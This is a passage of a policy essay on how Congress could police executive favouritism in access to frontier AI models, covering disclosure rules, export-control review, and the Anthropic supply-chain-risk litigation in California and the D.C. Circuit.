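Congress already handles secrets, so it has ways to address the objection that each additional user of a model like Mythos makes misuse or theft more likely. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists security clearances for staff, a secrecy oath for everyone in the House, and formal procedures for investigating suspected breaches. A handful of cleared staff could use the model on an isolated machine, or send it questions without holding the weights. Davidson and colleagues would share strategic capabilities more widely, with representatives of all parties. For military capabilities, a legislature needs to see how officials use the system but has little reason to run it itself.

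If Congress used Mythos through an executive agency, officials could see its investigators' questions and cut off their access. Buying directly from a developer avoids that, but a company that Congress regulates may then hold the questions. Direct purchase also would not guarantee service, since any House office using Fable 5 on 12 June would have lost it along with everyone else. Congress would need its own contracts with at least two developers, with clauses that bar the developers from reading its queries or giving them to the executive.

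Partisan use is harder to define in a legislature than in a government department. Davidson and colleagues say that government AI should not serve partisan interests. That rule is sensible for the tax authorities, but members of Congress belong to parties and criticise one another as part of their job. According to The Washington Post, the House's version of Copilot refuses to criticise parties or politicians, so members' offices cannot use it for much of their ordinary political work. Some offices use other chatbots for that. Anna Paulina Luna, the Republican whose office submitted the garbled amendment, said that she prefers Grok and her staffer prefers Claude.

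A ban on political questions would therefore mostly move them to tools that nobody supervises. It is more important to give the minority as good a model as the majority. Committee leaders control most committee staff and money, and if only they could use a restricted model, that would be another case of exclusive access. The separate majority and minority staffs in O'Keefe's proposed research office would help, if each had the same model and equal computing time. The existing rules against using official resources for campaign work should still apply to AI licences, as they do to telephones.

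## Enforcing the limits: disclosure, courts and informal pressure

The hardest privilege to police is one that no official ordered, such as the early access to GPT-5.6 that OpenAI's partners got. A ban on exclusive orders, licences and contracts would probably not cover that access, because officials only asked OpenAI to limit the launch. To limit this kind of pressure, Congress has to find out about such requests and make it safe for companies to refuse them.

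### Why companies agree to requests

A company that sold nothing to the government and had no foreign customers could ignore a call from the White House. The leading AI developers are not in that position. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explains how government purchasing can make a voluntary framework binding in practice, even though Trump's June order disclaims any licensing requirement. She describes three ways this can happen:

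- Congress can make something a condition of selling to the government. It did this for accessibility when it required agencies to buy technology that disabled people can use. Suppliers found it cheaper to change the whole product than to maintain a separate government version.
- The president can issue an order that agencies turn into contract clauses. The Energy Department did this with Trump's order against "woke AI", and warned that suppliers who break the clause may lose their contracts.
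- A purchasing officer can give bidders credit for having joined the framework. Developers would still be free to stay out, but they would score lower.

The last of these would be the hardest for Congress to notice, because officials could do it separately in thousands of purchases. It also affects developers without government contracts. A contractor that builds a product on someone else's model has to vouch for the whole product, so it passes the government's conditions on to the model's developer.

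Tillipman was forecasting, because the framework did not exist when she wrote. Her best precedent is FedRAMP, a security check for cloud services, which began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and later became law. But she also gives evidence that companies can push back. Defence contractors delayed and narrowed a set of cybersecurity rules for years. Technology leaders reportedly prevented the first planned signing of the June order, and Trump then signed a version that cut the government's preview from 90 days to 30. Companies seem to have the most leverage while officials are still writing the terms, and a single developer about to launch a model has much less.

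The threat of export controls works faster than purchasing, as developers could see from Lutnick's directive of 12 June. A developer that refused could also lose its existing sales. Within days of the June order, Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that showed a pattern of acting inconsistently with his AI policies.

### What a law could require

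Banning informal government requests to developers altogether would be a mistake, because officials who discover that a new model can break into banks' computer systems should call the developer at once. The law should instead deal with what happens after the call.

Congress could start by requiring any official who asks a developer to delay a model or limit it to certain users to record the request, the reason, the legal authority (or that there is none), the users affected and the end date. Congress would receive this record within three days, the deadline the FRONTIER Act sets for emergency orders. The developer would report the request separately, so a committee could compare the two accounts and question anyone who left something out. Export law already imposes a similar duty on American companies, which must tell the Commerce Department when a foreign government asks them to join certain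 boycotts, even if they refuse.

The law could also require officials to publish their criteria while keeping the test questions secret. Tillipman proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publish the general method and approve outside testers, and that the National Security Agency supply the details of threats in a confidential annex. But by June, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out Trump's order.

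Finally, the law should forbid officials from punishing a company for refusing. The government should still be free to stop buying from that company, as any customer is. But if, within six months of a refusal, an agency restricts the company's exports or tells other businesses to avoid it, the agency should have to prove that it would have done so anyway.

### What courts can review

To sue in a federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A developer can usually show this, but it may choose not to sue so that it stays on good terms with the government. An organisation left off a partner list has more difficulty, because officials can say that the developer made the choice. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue,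 because the platforms also had their own reasons for removing posts and the users had not shown that the officials caused their injuries. Individual legislators generally cannot sue on behalf of Congress either.

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts overturn an agency's final decision if it is unlawful or arbitrary, but an informal request is rarely a final decision. A plaintiff can still challenge coercion. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a New York regulator could not use threats against insurers to punish the association for its views. The ruling protects speech, however, and a software company that wants early access to a model may have no speech at stake.

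Export controls are even harder to challenge. In the Export Control Reform Act, Congress exempted the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including its rules on public notice and court review. Anthropic therefore could not ask a judge to decide under the APA whether the June directive was reasonable. It could have argued that Lutnick had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded his statutory powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court likened the second argument to a "Hail Mary pass", a long, desperate throw at the end of an American football game.

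Congress created this exemption and can narrow it. The June directive took a product away from American customers as well as foreign ones. Congress could allow ordinary court review of any export control that cuts off users inside the United States, with a deadline of a few weeks for a ruling. The exemption would still cover decisions that judges are poorly placed to make, such as whether a missile part should go to Turkey.

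Companies that lose out on a government contract can also complain to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which has 100 days to decide. If they complain in time, the agency must normally put the contract on hold. This does not help with a partner list, which may not involve a contract. GAO also reviews "other transactions" only in limited circumstances.

Secrecy can weaken even a good case. The government may show classified evidence to the judge alone, so the plaintiff cannot answer it. It may also claim that the case would expose state secrets, which sometimes ends the suit. A federal appeals court limited this secrecy in *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), holding that a Chinese-owned company forced to sell wind farms near a Navy site had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

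Records can also disappear before anyone asks for them. In an unrelated lawsuit over a Pentagon project, a judge ordered the department to keep its internal emails because the judge would otherwise have had to trust its lawyers' promise to do so without verification, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

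American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

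On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The first option would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, and the second would treat it as essential to national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th.

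At 3:47 the next afternoon, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Agencies began blocking Claude that day. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March, the same day Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about contract terms, "I think we are very close here."

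Congress had tried to prevent hasty designations. Section 3252 of the military code, the law Hegseth cited, required him to consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and notify congressional committees. Lin found that the whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after the public announcement. Hegseth did send letters to the committees, but they did not describe any less intrusive measures he had considered, so Congress learned little from them.

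Anthropic sued in California on 9 March. The Pentagon argued that the online posts had no legal force, but Judge Lin suspended the ban on 26 March and rejected the "Orwellian notion" that a company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government, as Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported. Under her injunction, the Pentagon could still decline to buy Claude or switch to another supplier.

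On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had largely abandoned its argument that Anthropic could use a back door to access Claude after the Pentagon had installed the model. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing and misused Section 3252. She also treated Hegseth's post as a final decision that a court could review, which should make it harder for officials to avoid review by announcing bans on social media.

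### The parallel case in Washington

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to designations under that law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Lin's injunction did not cover this designation. Anthropic filed its challenge there on the same day it filed the case before Lin.

On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the second designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that AI's unpredictability was itself a reason for concern, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk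 Label* reported. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Katsas.

The two courts interpreted different laws. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. The majority in Washington decided that the act covered a well-meaning supplier whose model might refuse a task. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the 2018 act required malice too.

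The Pentagon had also skipped a notice procedure that the 2018 act required. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority called this a harmless error. When considering the constitutional right to a hearing, the judges accepted that the matter was urgent because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

| | California | Washington |
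|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: designation suspended | 8 April: designation left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
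| Position in late November | Permanent injunction in force | Designation in force, rehearing requested |

The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic from its supply chain. Contractors have to remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

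Lin's account of the Pentagon's motive is more convincing than that of the majority in Washington, which found no causal connection between Anthropic's public statements and the designation (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's refusal mattered too, and the Pentagon might have dropped Claude even if the company had said nothing publicly.

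Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain why an aircraft parts maker should have to stop using Claude for its marketing.

### What the case shows about courts

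The case shows that courts can act quickly when the government denies a resource to a named company. Lin suspended the ban 17 days after Anthropic sued. But Anthropic had unusually good evidence, because Trump and Hegseth had announced their reasons online, and it could afford two lawsuits. Final rulings took 171 days in California and 200 in Washington, whereas the ban on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

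Anthropic's win under one law did not protect it from the other, which is another reason to write limits that apply whichever law officials cite. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override for any restriction on a model "regardless of the authority used".

The disagreement about motive matters for a ban on retaliation. If the Pentagon punished Anthropic only for refusing a contract term, as the Washington majority decided, the company's free-speech claim fails. A developer that quietly refused to drop a customer might have no such claim. Congress should therefore protect the refusal itself as well as what a company says about it. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing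 the Pentagon's demands.

The litigation leaves open how courts would respond if the executive favoured a company's competitor. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Neither court had to decide whether OpenAI got terms that officials had refused Anthropic, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. A favoured company has no reason to sue, and its competitors may not know about the favour.

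### What Congress can do without a court

A subpoena is Congress's strongest tool for getting documents, but officials can resist one for a long time. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. Subpoenas to companies usually work faster. A developer knows which accounts it opened and which officials called, and it cannot claim the president's privilege to keep advice secret. But Defense Daily reports that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress about their government work and to cooperate with the White House on those requests. This warns officials and gives nervous companies a reason to disclose less.

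The minority party usually cannot issue subpoenas. Export law partly solves this by letting the most senior minority member of the relevant committee demand confidential licensing information, just as the chairman can. Congress could create a similar power to request information from AI developers, but it should leave out the rule that stops members from disclosing confidential information unless the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest. A better rule would make the information public after 60 days unless officials persuaded the committee to keep it secret.

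Committees need classified annexes for details such as which flaw a model found in a Navy network. But if officials may also put the partners' names and the legal basis for the arrangement in an annex, members could learn of a favour and be unable to discuss it publicly. The law should specify what must be made public.

Auditors need records of how agencies use AI, which developers often cannot supply. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, or even the risk scores that a monitoring tool recorded for them. Congress would have to require agencies to log who used a model and why, and to let GAO check samples. O'Keefe suggests that AI systems could produce some of these reports automatically. An auditor would still have to compare them with the original logs, because the agency would control both.

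GAO suits this job better than the inspectors general inside each department because it works for Congress. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors.

These limits don't work if the people who know about a favour never write it down. Federal employees have some legal protection if they report abuses of authority. An employee of an AI developer may have none, because a company that agrees to a request has not necessarily broken any law. Congress could protect both groups when they take evidence to a committee member of either party, and cancel any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from doing so.

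Congress can also hold back money until it gets the information it asked for. In the December 2025 defence bill, it withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over videos of military strikes on boats. This puts pressure on the person responsible without stopping useful work, but Congress first has to pass a bill.

Congress also needs people who can understand the answers it receives, and the AI research office that O'Keefe proposes would have permanent technical staff. The majority would get more money than the minority, but the minority's share would be strongly protected. The office would run some tests itself but would mostly rely on tests by outsiders and the executive, so its staff would need to be able to recognize a bad test. O'Keefe does not want Congress to depend on CAISI, which answers to the president. The office would be most useful if Congress gave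 it the request reports as they arrived, because its staff could then check officials' claims about a model.

### A political party on the partner list

The Center for American Progress's example, in which only the president's party becomes a trusted partner before an election, is a good test of these rules. Officials would have a plausible security excuse for secretly choosing the Republican National Committee. Russian intelligence officers hacked the Democratic committee in 2016, so a party does need to find the flaws in its systems before an attacker does, but that need is the same for both parties.

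Suppose officials approve the Republican committee 60 days before the election. Under the arrangements of 2026, only the officials, the developer and the committee would need to know. If the Democrats learned of the approval from a leak, they could claim that the government had discriminated against them for their political views. But they would have to prove that officials, not the developer, had left them out, and they might well not get that proof until after the election.

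A law could require a report to Congress within three days and a public list within seven. The result might look like this:

| Day | Who would know | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The officials, the developer and the Republican committee | An official or employee could object or report it |
| 3 | Senior members of both parties on the relevant committees | Members could question the officials |
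| 7 | The public | The Democratic committee could ask for the same access and sue |
| 24 | Everyone | A judge as fast as Lin could suspend the approval |
| 60 | Election day | An appeal might still be under way |

Even if everything worked, the Republicans would have the model to themselves for more than three weeks of the campaign. A stricter rule for elections would prevent this by barring officials from approving access for any party or candidate without offering its rivals the same access on the same day. Congress would have to decide how small a party could be and still qualify.

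Officials could also keep the party's name off the list by approving a cybersecurity company that works for the Republican committee. To prevent this, the law would have to make partners disclose the clients for whom they use the model.

If the officials and the developer both kept quiet, Congress would learn nothing on day 3. Its best chance of finding out would be through an employee who came forward, or an auditor who compared the developer's accounts with the official list. Penalties for failing to report would deter some people, because a secret known to dozens of engineers and campaign staff is risky to keep. But a small group determined to hide a favour for 60 days might succeed.

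### Signs that a limit is failing

A committee should look for these warning signs:

- Officials keep renewing an emergency restriction for the same reasons. With 90-day orders, three renewals would make an emergency last almost a year.
- Officials admit that a partner list exists but publish only the number of names on it.
- Reports arrive after access has changed. A report due 30 days after the GPT-5.6 launch would have reached Congress 17 days after the public got the model. The chip-licensing records that Mast published in November 2026 stopped in May.
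- A developer reports a request that does not appear in the officials' records, or a launch suddenly shrinks and neither side reports a request.
- Officials lose in court under one law and do the same thing under another.
- The public part of each report gets shorter while the classified annex grows.
- A testing body stops publishing its results.
- Nobody who was refused access ever complains. They may be satisfied, but they may also be afraid of losing the next contract, so an auditor should ask them in private.
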